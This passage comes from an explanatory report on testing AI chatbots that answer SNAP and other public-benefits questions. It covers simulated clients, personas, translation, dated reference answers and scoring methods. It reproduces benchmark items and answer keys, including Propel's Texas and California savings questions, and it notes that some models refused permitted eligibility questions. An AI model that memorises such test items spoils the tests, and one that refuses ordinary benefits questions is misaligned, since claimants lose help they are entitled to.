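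Vals AI doesn't explain what it changed. The notice on the archived version says only that scores had "saturated", which is odd because the best model met only 71.7% of the criteria. The list of models doesn't explain the difference in averages, because removing Claude Fable 5, which is missing from the later averages, lowers the June one-shot average only from 42.9% to 41.1%. Vals AI describes both versions as having the same numbers of questions and criteria, the same client model and the same judge model. The remaining possible explanations are changes to the prompts, the wording of the questions or criteria, or the instructions to the client and the judge.

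Stricter grading should have lowered all four averages, but the two one-shot averages fell by 13 and 15 points while the conversational ones rose by three or four. With search alone, 11 of the 12 models ran fewer searches per question in version 1.1, while with both search and conversation, all 12 ran more. The opening message in June may have contained some of the background facts that the later one left out, or the client may have talked for longer in version 1.1, but neither explanation is confirmed.

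Whether search or conversation helps more depends on the version of the evaluation. In the June version, search helped six of the twelve models more than conversation did, but in version 1.1 conversation helped every model at least as much as search. GLM 5.1, an open model, gained 14.5 points from search and 11.4 from conversation in June, then 9.4 and 27.0 in version 1.1. An agency with money for one improvement could reasonably have chosen better search after the June results and better dialogue after the later ones, even though the models were the same. Results from new models won't show which aid helps more, because Vals AI now runs them only with both.

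A fifth condition, with all the facts in the opening message and no conversation, would make the gain from conversation easier to interpret. If a model scored 30% on the bare question, 55% with every fact supplied and 50% in conversation, then missing facts lowered its score by 25 points and conversation recovered 20 of them. If the conversational score were above 55%, the chatbot would be getting something from the client besides facts.

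### What the simulated client knows

The one full conversation that Vals AI has published, which starts from the Missouri question about leftover benefits, suggests what that something might be. The client's notes contain five points about the correct answer, when they should describe a person, with details such as when the last deposit arrived. One point is that the state removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, whether or not the person has used the card. Another is that a good reply should mention the notice period.

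The client never reveals the answer, and the chatbot met only three of the five criteria. But the notes seem to influence the conversation. The chatbot's first reply is a long answer with no questions in it. The client responds with five bullet points of follow-ups, starting with which of two federal options Missouri uses, which its notes already answer. It also asks about the notice period. It supplies two deposit dates and says it can't phone during business hours, though none of this is in the notes. At the end it writes out everything it has learned, including the phone numbers. A person worried about their groceries might well have stopped after the paragraph headed "Short answer".

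Vals AI attributes the gain from conversation to chatbots behaving like caseworkers and asking good questions. In this sample, however, the client asked the questions. The problem may be rare, since this is only one sample and the Indiana question about a work bonus has the right kind of context. Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 to play the client because it followed its instructions with 99.89% fidelity. That figure doesn't measure how closely the model resembles a claimant, and if the instructions contain the answer, following them faithfully makes the test worse.

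The remedy is to keep the client's facts and the reference answer in separate files. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test where a chatbot matches people to 3,971 social services in Indiana. The simulated client receives its need, its constraints and any compromise it would accept, while only the scoring software receives the correct service. The client mentions a compromise, such as a different day, only if the chatbot asks whether the relevant constraint can change. For the savings question, the client's instructions could look like this:

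| Instruction | Content |
|---|---|
| Opening message | I have $10,000 in the bank, can I get food stamps? |
| Tell only if asked | Lives alone in Arkansas, aged 34, no disability, never had SNAP, earns $1,100 a month, ordinary savings account |
| Does not know | Whether Arkansas limits savings, or what "countable resources" means |
| When to stop | As soon as the reply gives something to act on, and after four messages at most |
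| Never shown to the client | The $5,500 limit, the reference answer, the scoring rule |

The "does not know" row is easy to forget. Without it, the model playing the applicant will tend to understand every official term the chatbot uses, and the test will miss chatbot questions that a real applicant couldn't answer.

Someone should then read a sample of conversations for leaks and invented facts. Toles and colleagues had a team member take the chatbot's place for 39 eligibility decisions. That person got 89.7% right, and a review found that none of the mistakes came from an unfaithful reply by the simulated household. This check takes little effort and also shows that the test is solvable.

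### How simulated clients differ from people

A simulated client may be easier to help than a person, even when its instructions are clean. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. On the same 165 tasks, the same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

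The transcripts suggest why. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. On a benefits test, a client simulated this way would volunteer its state and income, so the test couldn't show whether the chatbot would have asked for them.

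A simulator can also get the average about right but individual tasks wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) picked 18 of the shop tasks, spread evenly from those where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to those where it had always succeeded. The simulated average was therefore 50%, and the agent's success rate with people in the United States was close, at 45.2%. But on the tasks with a simulated success rate of zero, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on those with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Some of the first difference is probably luck, since an agent that fails a task five times out of five will often do better when tested again, but luck doesn't explain the second well. Changing which model played the customer also moved the agent's score on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0%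 to 75.9%.

Bean and colleagues found much the same in medicine. Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and they struggled with different scenarios. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one, whereas real people given the same facts disagree more.

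For civic questions, the most worrying difference between simulated and real users may be how often they object to a wrong answer. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged something the user said, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. People who replied disputed the challenge 19% of the time when the assistant was right and 24% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell a correct challenge from a mistaken one. For a GPT-based simulator, the figures were 21% and 49%. A simulated client like that gives a mistaken chatbot a chance to correct itself that most claimants would not. Simulators vary, though, and Huang recommends measuring each one. Three others came close to real users on a related measure, how much more they object after a challenge than after agreement.

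Some evidence on simulated users is more favourable. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), a test of hospital referrals, used GPT-4o to play patients and found that its conversations resembled those of three physicians in the same role. The tested models' results followed much the same trends when DeepSeek-Chat replaced GPT-4o. These findings give some support to comparing models this way, but they are weaker evidence that simulated patients behave like real ones, because a physician playing a patient knows which symptoms to mention. User profiles may also help. According to Zhou and colleagues, *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulators with such profiles agreed better with human ratings.

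Most of the people in these experiments were also playing a part. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, and someone who isn't really ill or short of food may give up sooner than someone who is. So the human figures aren't a perfect standard either, though they come from people who didn't know the answer.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person is not a reliable fix. Zhou and colleagues wrote such a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain and reporting whether the ranking holds. For a SNAP test, people who have applied for benefits could ask the chatbots 40 questions, working from fact cards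 without a script.

### Choosing personas

Some details in a persona, such as state, income and household size, can change the correct answer. Others, such as age, schooling and temper, often change only how the person writes, although age also matters under SNAP rules. A builder who changes both kinds at once can't tell whether a chatbot failed because of the rule or because of how the person wrote. It is better to write several personas with the same facts but different writing styles, and compare the chatbot's answers.

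A client's manner can matter a great deal. HoosierHelp has five kinds of client, with 48 conversations for each. These are the shares of conversations in which two of the stronger models chose exactly the right services.

| Client's behaviour | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and direct | 85% | 81% |
| Impatient | 79% | 81% |
| Asks for something the chatbot can't do | 71% | 73% |
| Rambling | 60% | 67% |
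| Contradicts themselves once | 42% | 19% |

The client who contradicts themselves would have given the true fact if asked, so most of that drop reflects a failure to ask. The contradictions are rather artificial, however. In one example, the client says in a single sentence that Thursday morning is fine and that it is impossible. People more often say one thing in their first message and something else in their fourth. Li and colleagues also gave the five behaviours equal shares, which makes weaknesses easier to find but doesn't reflect how common each behaviour is among real callers.

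The facts can likewise be chosen to cover the rules or to reflect the population. Toles and colleagues made a set of households for each purpose. For the first, they generated 10,000 households at random and kept 56 that together covered every route through the eligibility rules. For the second, they drew 25 households from population statistics. The correct answer was "eligible" in 47.9% of cases in the first set and 15.5% in the second. The first set is better for finding faults, while the second gives a fairer idea of ordinary performance. The second is still only a rough guide, because drawing each characteristic separately can produce combinations of income, housing and age that rarely occur in real life.

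Personas are a poor substitute for recruiting people from the groups a service has to reach. Seshadri and colleagues had White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) do the same tasks with an agent, which succeeded for 50.6% of the White speakers and 39.4% of the Black speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people. Simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for the AAVE speakers, whom the agent served worse, with an average error across difficulty levels of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the other group. Asking a model to imitate a dialect may not help, and the researchers cite earlier work in which such prompts produced stereotypes.

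### Asking the same question in another language

Tests of chatbots on voting questions have found a gap between their English and Spanish answers. Anyone who reports such a gap has to rule out the translation as its cause. A translated question is equivalent to the original if it gives the chatbot the same facts, leaves out the same facts and sounds like something a person would write.

Translators tend to tidy up the wording of questions. If "food stamps" becomes "Programa de Asistencia Nutricional Suplementaria", the Spanish version contains the program's official name, which the English one lacks. "Estampillas de comida" is closer to what people say. The translation should also keep spelling mistakes and mistaken beliefs. Grammar can add a fact that the English left out. "I'm retired" doesn't reveal the writer's gender, but "estoy jubilada" shows that the writer is a woman. Slang can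 suggest a country of origin, which matters if the chatbot then brings up immigration status unprompted.

A workable way to translate the questions starts with a list of the facts each one states and omits. A bilingual adviser uses the list and the English original to write the question in Spanish as a client would ask it. A second person, who hasn't seen the original, translates the Spanish back into English, and a third compares the result with the list. Some questions should be written first in Spanish and then translated into English, or the test will contain only questions that English speakers ask. If a model simulates the client, its replies need the same check, because they may be in much more formal Spanish than the opening message.

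The reference answer should stay the same in both languages, apart from practical details such as a link to the Spanish form, so that the builder can compare scores for each pair. If the Spanish version of a question scores lower, a bilingual reader should check both conversations before anyone attributes the gap to the chatbot, since the client may have left out a fact in one of them.

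## Writing reference answers for a place and a date

The reference answer to a question can reverse when the person lives in a different state, though it should stay the same when the question is translated. Propel tests this with two SNAP questions that differ only in the name of the state. In both, someone who lost their job two months ago, has had no income since and has $10,000 in a bank account asks whether they can get food stamps. The expected answer is "no" in Texas and "yes" in California. The chatbot may reply only YES, NO or REFUSE.

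Propel wrote the pair in early 2025, and both answers were still correct in June 2026. USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026), a chart of each state's limits, lists a $5,000 limit for Texas and none for California. The proposed federal rule that could reverse the California answer had not taken effect by early December.

Both answers have exceptions. Texas sets no limit for households that qualify through SSI or Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main cash welfare program for families, according to Texas Health and Human Services' *B-470, Categorically Eligible Households* (2026). In California, Los Angeles County DPSS's *Modified Categorical Eligibility* (2020) lists households that still face a limit, such as those with a member disqualified for deliberately breaking the program's rules. Savings also count when the county decides who gets expedited service,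 the fast track for urgent cases, so a Californian with $10,000 can qualify but may wait longer than someone with no savings. A one-word reply doesn't show whether a chatbot knows these details.

On the Texas question, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed and the more advanced Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, while GPT-4o Mini and o3 Mini passed and o1 refused. On the California question, the Anthropic and Google models all passed, and the OpenAI models either answered wrongly or refused. A pass on Texas alone is weak evidence, because a model that applies the federal limit everywhere will also answer "no". It is better to count the two questions as one item that needs both answers right. A model that picks yes or no at random would pass each question half the time, but the pair only a quarter of the time.

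The pair belongs to a set of 25 cases, on which scores ranged from 48% for GPT-4o Mini to 80% for the two Gemini models. Each case counts for four percentage points, so o1, at 76%, got one fewer case right than the Gemini models.

The question in Propel's later comparison named no state. The best models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some answers even gave Nebraska as a state where $10,000 is allowed, since the limit there is $25,000. Propel describes the answers by model generation and doesn't report a score for each model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

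The answer key wrongly included Alaska in its list of 13 states with asset limits. USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2025), dated August, already showed no limit there, which left 12. A model that correctly omitted Alaska would have seemed wrong. Propel's first post, from early 2025, also gave the federal limit as $2,750, while the September article gave $3,000. The limit changes only in October, so the two figures can't both have been right. Propel knows SNAP well, but every answer still needs a source and a date beside it.

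### A record for each answer

The record below is for the Texas question. Its main source is Texas Health and Human Services' *A-1220, Limits* (2015), a short page in the state's handbook for benefits staff.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | I lost my job 2 months ago and have $10,000 in my bank account. I live in Texas. Can I get food stamps? |
| Federal rule | 7 CFR 273.8 sets the ordinary asset limit; 7 CFR 273.2(j) lets states apply a different one |
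| State rule | Handbook page A-1220: countable resources of $5,000 or less |
| Local rule | None for this question |
| As-of date | 1 December 2026 |
| Valid from | 1 October 2015 or earlier (the page's last revision) |
| Valid to | Open |
| Deciding facts | Whether the household qualifies through SSI or TANF cash; whether some of the money is exempt, such as a recent tax refund |
| Answer for each branch | Qualifies through SSI or TANF cash: savings don't matter. Otherwise, over $5,000 in countable savings: no. $5,000 or less: savings are no obstacle, but other rules apply |
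| Must not suggest | Giving money away in order to qualify |
| Source | Web address of the page, plus a dated copy saved as a PDF |
| Reviewer | Name and role of a Texas benefits specialist, and the date they checked |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or when USDA issues a final rule, if sooner |

The validity dates cover the whole period in which the rule applies, and a test case can use any as-of date inside it.

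The warning about giving money away comes from the same handbook. Suppose the person gives $5,000 to a sister and keeps $5,000. Under Texas Health and Human Services' *A-1210, General Policy* (2024), the state adds the gift back, finds the household $5,000 over the limit and bars it from SNAP for 12 months. A chatbot could state the limit correctly and still cause that loss by suggesting that the person give money away.

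Recording the rules at every level of government is worthwhile because the levels depend on one another. The Texas Administrative Code refers to the federal regulations for the ordinary limit. California's waiver is based on a state law, *Cal. Welf. and Inst. Code § 18901.5*, which requires the program to follow federal law and regulations. A change in federal law or regulations could therefore reverse the California answer without a vote by the state legislature. If each record lists the federal regulation it relies on, one search finds all the answers that need checking when that regulation changes.

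### When the rule changes

A record may need a second version when a rule changes. Indiana used to allow $5,000 in savings through the same option as Texas, but it dropped the option on 1 July 2026, according to *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility for SNAP*, a guide for applicants (Paluzzi, 2026). The ordinary federal limit now applies to most households there. The record for a 40-year-old with $4,000 in savings and no disability therefore needs one version for dates before 1 July 2026 and another for dates from then on.

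| Version | Valid from | Valid to | Limit | Do the savings rule out SNAP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2025 or earlier | 30 June 2026 | $5,000 | No |
| 2 | 1 July 2026 | Open | $3,000 | Yes |

The editor closes the first version and adds the second without overwriting anything, because anyone judging a chatbot's reply from May 2026 will need the first. The answer for a person with $10,000 is the same in both versions, but a rubric criterion that requires the answer to mention $5,000 no longer applies.

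USDA's proposal would have a similar effect in far more places. In California, a household is exempt from the asset test because the county gives it a family-planning brochure paid for with TANF money, or makes one available online. Under the proposed rule, that kind of service would no longer qualify a household for the exemption. For most people with $10,000 in assets, the California answer would become "no", while the Texas answer would stay "no" but with a lower asset limit.

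An editor can draft the new versions now, marked as proposed, but should not use them for scoring. USDA (2019) proposed a similar change and took comments until September of that year. It withdrew the plan in June 2021, according to the Food Research & Action Center's *Broad Based Categorical Eligibility*. Anyone who had changed the California answer in 2019 would have been marking correct replies wrong ever since. Comments on the new proposal close on 10 December 2026, and it has no effective date. USDA expects the full effect only in fiscal year 2029, according to *Map shows where new food stamp rules could hit hardest* (Higham, 2026).

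### Four dates for one rule

Legislators pass a rule on one date, and it may take effect on another. Offices may start applying it on a third date, and the official page may change on a fourth. A reference answer that doesn't specify which date it uses can match the written rule but be wrong about what offices are doing.

The 2025 law that restricted SNAP for noncitizens illustrates the gaps. The president signed it on 4 July 2025, and the restrictions took effect that day, according to the State of Maine's *SNAP Rule #241*. USDA sent states its memo on implementing the restrictions on 31 October, according to the National Governors Association's *SNAP HR1 Implementation and Shutdown Timeline* (2026). Maine also had to propose changes to its own rules to match the federal law. For months, a caseworker following the state's written rules could have given a different answer from a lawyer reading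 the federal law.

The same law extended work requirements to an estimated 1.6 million more households, according to *SNAP's New Reality* (Huang, Zhang and Hinds, 2026). *USDA* (Richardson, 2026) dated these requirements to 1 February 2026, but a single date is probably too simple. According to *SNAP work rules expand to age 64 as December payments resume nationwide*, from the news aggregator Particle News, the requirements applied at once to new applicants, but to current recipients only when they next renewed. If so, the right answer on the same day could have differed for two neighbours of the same age and income. The record would need to include whether the person already receives SNAP and when they must renew.

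State rules can also lag behind the benefits they describe. The new federal benefit amounts applied from 1 October 2026, but the Rhode Island Department of Human Services' *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (218-RICR-20-00-1)* (2026), which amended the state's rules to include them, was open for comment until 25 October. A tester who copied figures from the old rule text in mid-October would have recorded the previous year's amounts.

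Sometimes an office misses the legal deadline. Huff and Draeger-Mazer (2026) reported in *Texas SNAP participation drops to a 17-year low amid fed changes* that Texas was deciding 64% of SNAP applications within the required 30 days, when the standard is 95%. A chatbot that answers "When will I hear back?" with "within 30 days" states the rule correctly but is wrong for about a third of applicants. The reference answer should give the deadline and say that many decisions come later.

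A rule's effective date generally determines what someone is entitled to, while the date offices start applying it determines what that person is likely to get. If the two dates differ, a good answer explains both. The date on the official page mainly helps explain why a chatbot got something wrong. For deadlines such as voter registration, the record should also include the hour and time zone.

### Answers with conditions

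When the question leaves out a fact the answer depends on, the reference answer has to cover more than one case. ConditionalQA, a public dataset built from GOV.UK pages, stores answers with the conditions under which they hold.

Majithia and colleagues instead used a single expected answer for each question. The judge model then doesn't have to work out which of a page's rules apply, which simplifies scoring and removes one source of grading errors. However, the tested chatbot receives only the question. If a fact that decides the answer appears only in the persona, the chatbot can't use it and may lose marks for covering cases that don't apply to the persona.

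Propel's test about reporting a new job shows how added facts narrow an answer. In the first version, a SNAP recipient has just been hired, and the model must choose when they have to report the new income. The expected choice is "it depends", but GPT-4o Mini and o3 Mini chose "immediately", and the Claude Sonnet models chose "after the first paycheck". The second version adds that the person lives in California and that their reporting threshold is "N/A". The expected answer becomes that they can wait until their next report or renewal, and only o1 got it right. This answer matches Los Angeles County's policy, which exempts households with no threshold from reporting income changes before their next report or renewal.

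"It depends" can earn the mark in the first version, but it doesn't help the person who asked. A reference answer with conditions should name only the facts that affect the result, explain what follows from each, and put the most common branch first. If the savings question doesn't name a state, the answer should start with the fact that most states ignore savings, then list the states with limits and the exceptions within those states. Each branch should also have its own test case with all the facts supplied, to check whether the chatbot can apply the branch or only mention it.

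Legal researchers who compare state laws often use a similar layout. They take one question, such as whether the state limits a SNAP applicant's savings, and record an answer for each state and year. This quickly turns one question into 50 test cases. But one answer per year can't show a mid-year change, such as the one Indiana made to its limit in 2026, so it is safer to give each answer a start and end date.

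### Rules written as code

If a rule is mostly arithmetic, software can compute the reference answer. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, publishes tax and benefit rules as open-source code for this kind of calculation. The Texas asset test is short enough to write out:

> Countable resources = savings − exempt money + the value of the best car above $22,500 + the value of each other car above $8,700
>
> The household passes if the total is $5,000 or less.

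Here is the result for four invented households that have at most one car and don't qualify through SSI or TANF cash.

| Savings | Exempt money | Car | Countable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | None | None | $10,000 | Fails |
| $10,000 | $6,000 tax refund from two months ago | None | $4,000 | Passes |
| $4,900 | None | $22,400 | $4,900 | Passes |
| $4,900 | None | $23,000 | $5,400 | Fails |

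The second household has the same bank balance as the person in Propel's question and gets the opposite result. Code can produce hundreds of such cases, including many close to the limit, where a chatbot that only approximates the rule will make mistakes. The program can also store each year's maximum benefit in a table and use the as-of date to select the right one.

The main risk is that a programmer's misreading affects every answer the code produces. A caseworker should work through a sample by hand, with extra cases near each limit, before anyone scores a chatbot with the results. Code also can't answer questions like "They lost my form, what do I do?", which depend on procedure and judgement.

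### Places where the rules are hard to pin down

The UK government sets some rules for the whole country and leaves others to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, patients pay prescription charges only in England, and Scotland has its own disability benefit for adults in place of the Personal Independence Payment. CitizenQuery-UK takes the expected answer for a Scottish persona from a single GOV.UK page, so the answer is only as good as that page's coverage of Scotland. A careful builder writes a separate version for each nation where the rules differ, and labels an answer "UK" only after someone has checked it for all four nations.

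Reference answers need to separate programs as well as places. "Does California look at my savings?" has no right answer unless the question names the program. According to an *Info Sheet CalFresh and Medi Cal Elderly and Persons with Disabilities*, Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for people on low incomes, is unlike SNAP in California because since 1 January 2026 it has checked the assets of most applicants who are 65 or older or have a long-term disability, with limits that start at $130,000.

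County procedures are harder to establish because offices often don't publish them. Los Angeles County publishes its procedures, although the page on asset rules dates from March 2020. Elsewhere, the tester has to ask the office, preferably by email rather than by phone so that there is a record, and ideally ask a second member of staff too. If the two replies differ, the reference answer can still say whom to contact and what to ask. If nobody at the office will confirm a procedure, the question should not count toward the accuracy score. These answers also need an earlier review date than ones based on law, since an office can change its procedures without telling anyone.

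Official pages can be wrong, simplified or misleading when read alone. The formula above exempts the first $22,500 of a car's value, as the Texas handbook does, but USDA's June 2026 chart gives $22,000. A household with $4,900 in savings and a car worth $22,400 passes the $5,000 resource test under the first figure and fails it under the second. An older copy of the handbook chapter, Texas Health and Human Services' *A-1200, Resources*, gives $15,000. Another handbook page lists a large group of Texas households as having no resource limit, which is true only because they had to pass the $5,000 test to join that group.

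News reports also contain errors. Higham listed four states as not using the option, but USDA's June chart shows that two of them, Alaska and Idaho, do use it. She also left out five states that are missing from the chart, including Tennessee and Utah. She may have arrived at four by subtracting the chart's total of 46 from 50, but that total includes the District of Columbia and two territories, so the subtraction undercounts the states that don't use the option.

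The usual order of authority is the law, then regulations, then the agency's manual, then summaries and charts. Caseworkers tend to follow the manual, though, so when it conflicts with the law, the reference answer should cover what the office will probably decide, what the law requires and how to appeal.

Experts can disagree even with all the sources in front of them. Propel expects a state agency, which thinks about all its clients, to answer some questions differently from a legal aid lawyer, who represents one. Other disagreements come from ambiguity in the rules. The Texas handbook exempts a federal tax refund for 12 months, but exempts money for only six months if it is mixed with ordinary savings. It isn't obvious which limit applies to a refund that someone paid into their current account eight months ago.

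In such cases, two experts should answer separately from the same facts and cite their sources. If they differ over what the law means, the tester can ask the agency for a written interpretation and accept either answer until the agency replies. If they differ over what the person should do, the scoring rule should cover only the points they agree on. The tester should record both opinions so that the next reviewer doesn't have to rediscover the problem.

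### Keeping the answers current

Some reference answers written for SNAP questions in June 2025 would have become wrong within weeks. The table covers only some of the changes to SNAP up to October 2026. Its information on the Texas purchase ban comes from *What Texans need to know about upcoming SNAP restrictions* (Bora and Keemahill, 2026).

| Date | Change | Question affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | New limits on noncitizens take effect in law | I'm not a citizen. Can I get SNAP? |
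| 1 October 2025 | Maximum for one person rises to $298 | What's the most I can get? |
| 24 October 2025 | USDA confirms it won't fund November benefits during the government shutdown | Will I get my benefits in November? |
| 31 October 2025 | Two federal judges rule that it must provide them | The same |
| 12 November 2025 | President signs a funding law | The same |
| 1 April 2026 | Texas bans buying candy and sweetened drinks with SNAP | Can I buy candy with my card? |
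| 1 July 2026 | Indiana's asset limit falls to the federal level | I have $4,000 saved. Can I apply? |
| 1 October 2026 | Maximum for one person rises to $306 | What's the most I can get? |

The answer to the question about November benefits went out of date fastest. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Benefit Issuance* (2025), a memo dated 13 November, follows up six earlier rounds of guidance from the previous five weeks. The as-of date for that answer needs to include the day, because "November 2025" would be useless.

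Software can start the monitoring by comparing each source page with its saved copy every night. A person still has to read the differences, since most edits to a web page don't change a rule. The comparison also misses pages that should have changed but didn't, so someone needs to follow the official registers and agency memos and put known dates, such as the October adjustment, in a calendar. Links can also break when an agency changes its web addresses. The USDA office that runs SNAP did this between November 2025 and June 2026, when it changed its name from the Food and Nutrition Service to the Food and Nutrition Administration.

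When a rule changes, the tester can often keep the question and add a new version of the answer. Some questions need splitting. "Can I buy candy with SNAP?" once had the same answer everywhere, but the answer now depends on the state, because 18 states have federal permission to restrict purchases. Propel's *SNAP Restriction Waivers* warns that the start dates it gives are USDA targets and may differ from those in the states' documents. Other questions, such as the one about November 2025, are no longer useful as current test cases, so the tester should remove them from the live score but archive them with their dates.

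Testers can use the archive to re-score old replies if they saved the full text and date of each. Suppose a chatbot gave $292 as the maximum benefit in August 2025 and repeated it in November. Only the August reply was right. Scoring both against the current figure of $306 would mark both wrong and understate the chatbot's accuracy in August. If a model answers from memory, it is also useful to compare its reply with the law as it stood when the model's training data ended. When Propel tested models in February 2025, most gave the previous year's income limits and generally labelled them as such. They had learned the rule but not the update, which a developer can fix by supplying the current figures.

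Majithia and colleagues expect their answers to go out of date almost as soon as they publish them, because GOV.UK changes constantly. They plan to publish periodic "diffs", which list exactly what changed between two versions of a file, but these were still in development in February 2026. Users could then update the test without downloading a new one, and see which old scores a change affects.

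How well this works depends on how the team produces the diffs. If a model writes new questions whenever a page changes, the wording and difficulty will change along with the rule, and nobody will know whether a lower score comes from the new law or the new questions. It would be safer to keep the original question wherever it still makes sense and change only the answer, its dates and its source.

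## Scoring partly correct answers

Once the reference answer exists, the tester has to decide how to mark a reply that matches only part of it. In one invented test case, a person writes, "they turned down my food stamps because of my savings but half of it is my tax refund, what can i do". The reference answer has five facts:

1. The person can ask for a fair hearing.
2. They must ask within 90 days of the decision.
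3. They can ask by phone or in writing.
4. They can bring a friend or a lawyer.
5. They can see their case file first.

The chatbot replies:

> You can ask for a fair hearing by phone or in writing. You can bring a friend or a lawyer, and you're allowed to see your case file first. You can also send in a new application at any time.

Everything in the reply is true, but it leaves out the deadline. Someone who relies on it and waits four months will lose the right to a hearing. The four common scoring methods give the reply widely different scores, and the rubric score also depends on how the expert assigns points.

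| Method | What the scorer checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Whether the model picks "ask for a fair hearing" from a list | 100% |
| All-or-nothing | Whether the reply contains every required fact | 0% |
| Atomic claims | How closely the reply's claims match the five facts | 80% |
| Expert rubric, equal points | How many of six criteria the reply meets | 83% |
| Expert rubric, weighted | The same six, with more points for the important ones | 68% |

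### Multiple choice and free text

Multiple choice takes the least work to score, because software only has to compare a letter with the answer key. The 100% in the table assumes that a model able to write the reply would also pick the right option. If a question asked for the deadline and offered 30, 60, 90 and 120 days, a model might pick 90 and still not mention the deadline to someone who asks what to do.

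In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency measured how far models' results differ between multiple-choice and free-text answers. Their test, PubHealthBench, has 8,090 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from 687 government documents on public health. Each question has one right option and six wrong ones. The researchers tested 24 models on multiple-choice questions, then removed the options from 760 questions that experts had reviewed and asked the same models to answer in their own words. These are the results for seven of the models.

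| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 92.9% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 71% |
| o1 | 91.8% | 74% |
| o3-Mini | 88.3% | 70% |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.8% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.3% | 52% |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The change in ranking between multiple choice and free text is more informative. GPT-4.5 had the best multiple-choice score but was 15 points behind o1 on free text. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B were less than a point apart on multiple choice, which gave almost no basis for choosing between them, but 33 points apart on free text.

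Part of the drop comes from stricter marking. The judge model accepted a free-text answer only if it included every key detail and any extra details appeared in six passages of guidance the researchers supplied. An answer could therefore fail for including a true statement from elsewhere in the guidance, which can't happen in multiple choice. Harris and colleagues had another model sort the errors and conclude that omissions and contradictions were the main problem, while unsupported extras mattered less.

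Several of o1's worst mistakes were about timing. When asked how long a care home should keep up heightened surveillance after treating a scabies outbreak, it answered four weeks instead of the 12 weeks in the guidance. A multiple-choice version of the question would have shown the model the right number.

The researchers also tested five people who weren't public health specialists. With a search engine and a suggested limit of about two minutes per question, they scored 88% on multiple choice. The best models scored higher. The participants didn't take the free-text version, so the study doesn't show whether the models' written answers were better than what a person would find.

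### All-or-nothing scoring

The Government Digital Service's assessors rate a GOV.UK Chat answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK, so a partly correct answer fails. By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90% by March 2026. The Government Digital Service says failed answers often address some parts of the question but not others.

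The standard is strict, which suits a government service, and it is easy for the public to understand. However, a reply with no deadline and a reply with an invented deadline are both counted in the 10% that fail. An agency that wants to know whether its assistant is getting safer needs to sort the failures into at least "incomplete" and "wrong".

All-or-nothing scores also depend on how much each question requires. Suppose a model gets each required point right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will answer 59% of questions fully if each has five points, and 35% if each has ten. Two such scores are comparable only if their questions require about the same number of points. Scores are even harder to compare when tests use different scoring methods. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports five medical tests on one scale from 0 to 100, but a score of 50 doesn't mean the same thing on all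 of them, because some give partial credit and others require a model to pass every check on a case.

The required list should therefore be short. For the fair hearing question, it should include the right to a hearing and the deadline. The right to see the case file is useful, but a reply that omits it shouldn't count as a failure.

### Counting claims: the CitizenQuery-UK method

Majithia and colleagues needed a method that gives partial credit without an expert reading each reply, since they tested most of their models on 7,355 questions. After software has removed replies that decline to answer, their scoring has three steps:

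1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits the expected answer into separate facts. The researchers do this once and store the result, so that every chatbot faces the same list.
2. The same model splits the chatbot's reply into atomic claims.
3. It takes each claim in turn and decides whether the facts in the expected answer support it.

The score uses three counts. K is the number of facts in the expected answer, K̂ ("K-hat") is the number of claims in the reply, and S is the number of those claims that the expected answer supports.

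> Precision = S / K̂
>
> Recall = min(S / K, 1)
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
>
> Verbosity = K̂ − K

Precision is the share of the reply that the expected answer supports. Recall is meant to show how much of the expected answer the reply covers, and it can't exceed 1. F1@K is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall can't make up for poor precision.

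The fair hearing reply makes five claims: the hearing, how to ask for it, who can come, the case file and the new application. The expected answer supports the first four. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1@K is 0.8, and verbosity is 0. A rambling reply with 12 claims, six of them supported, would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1, an F1@K of 0.67 and a verbosity of +7.

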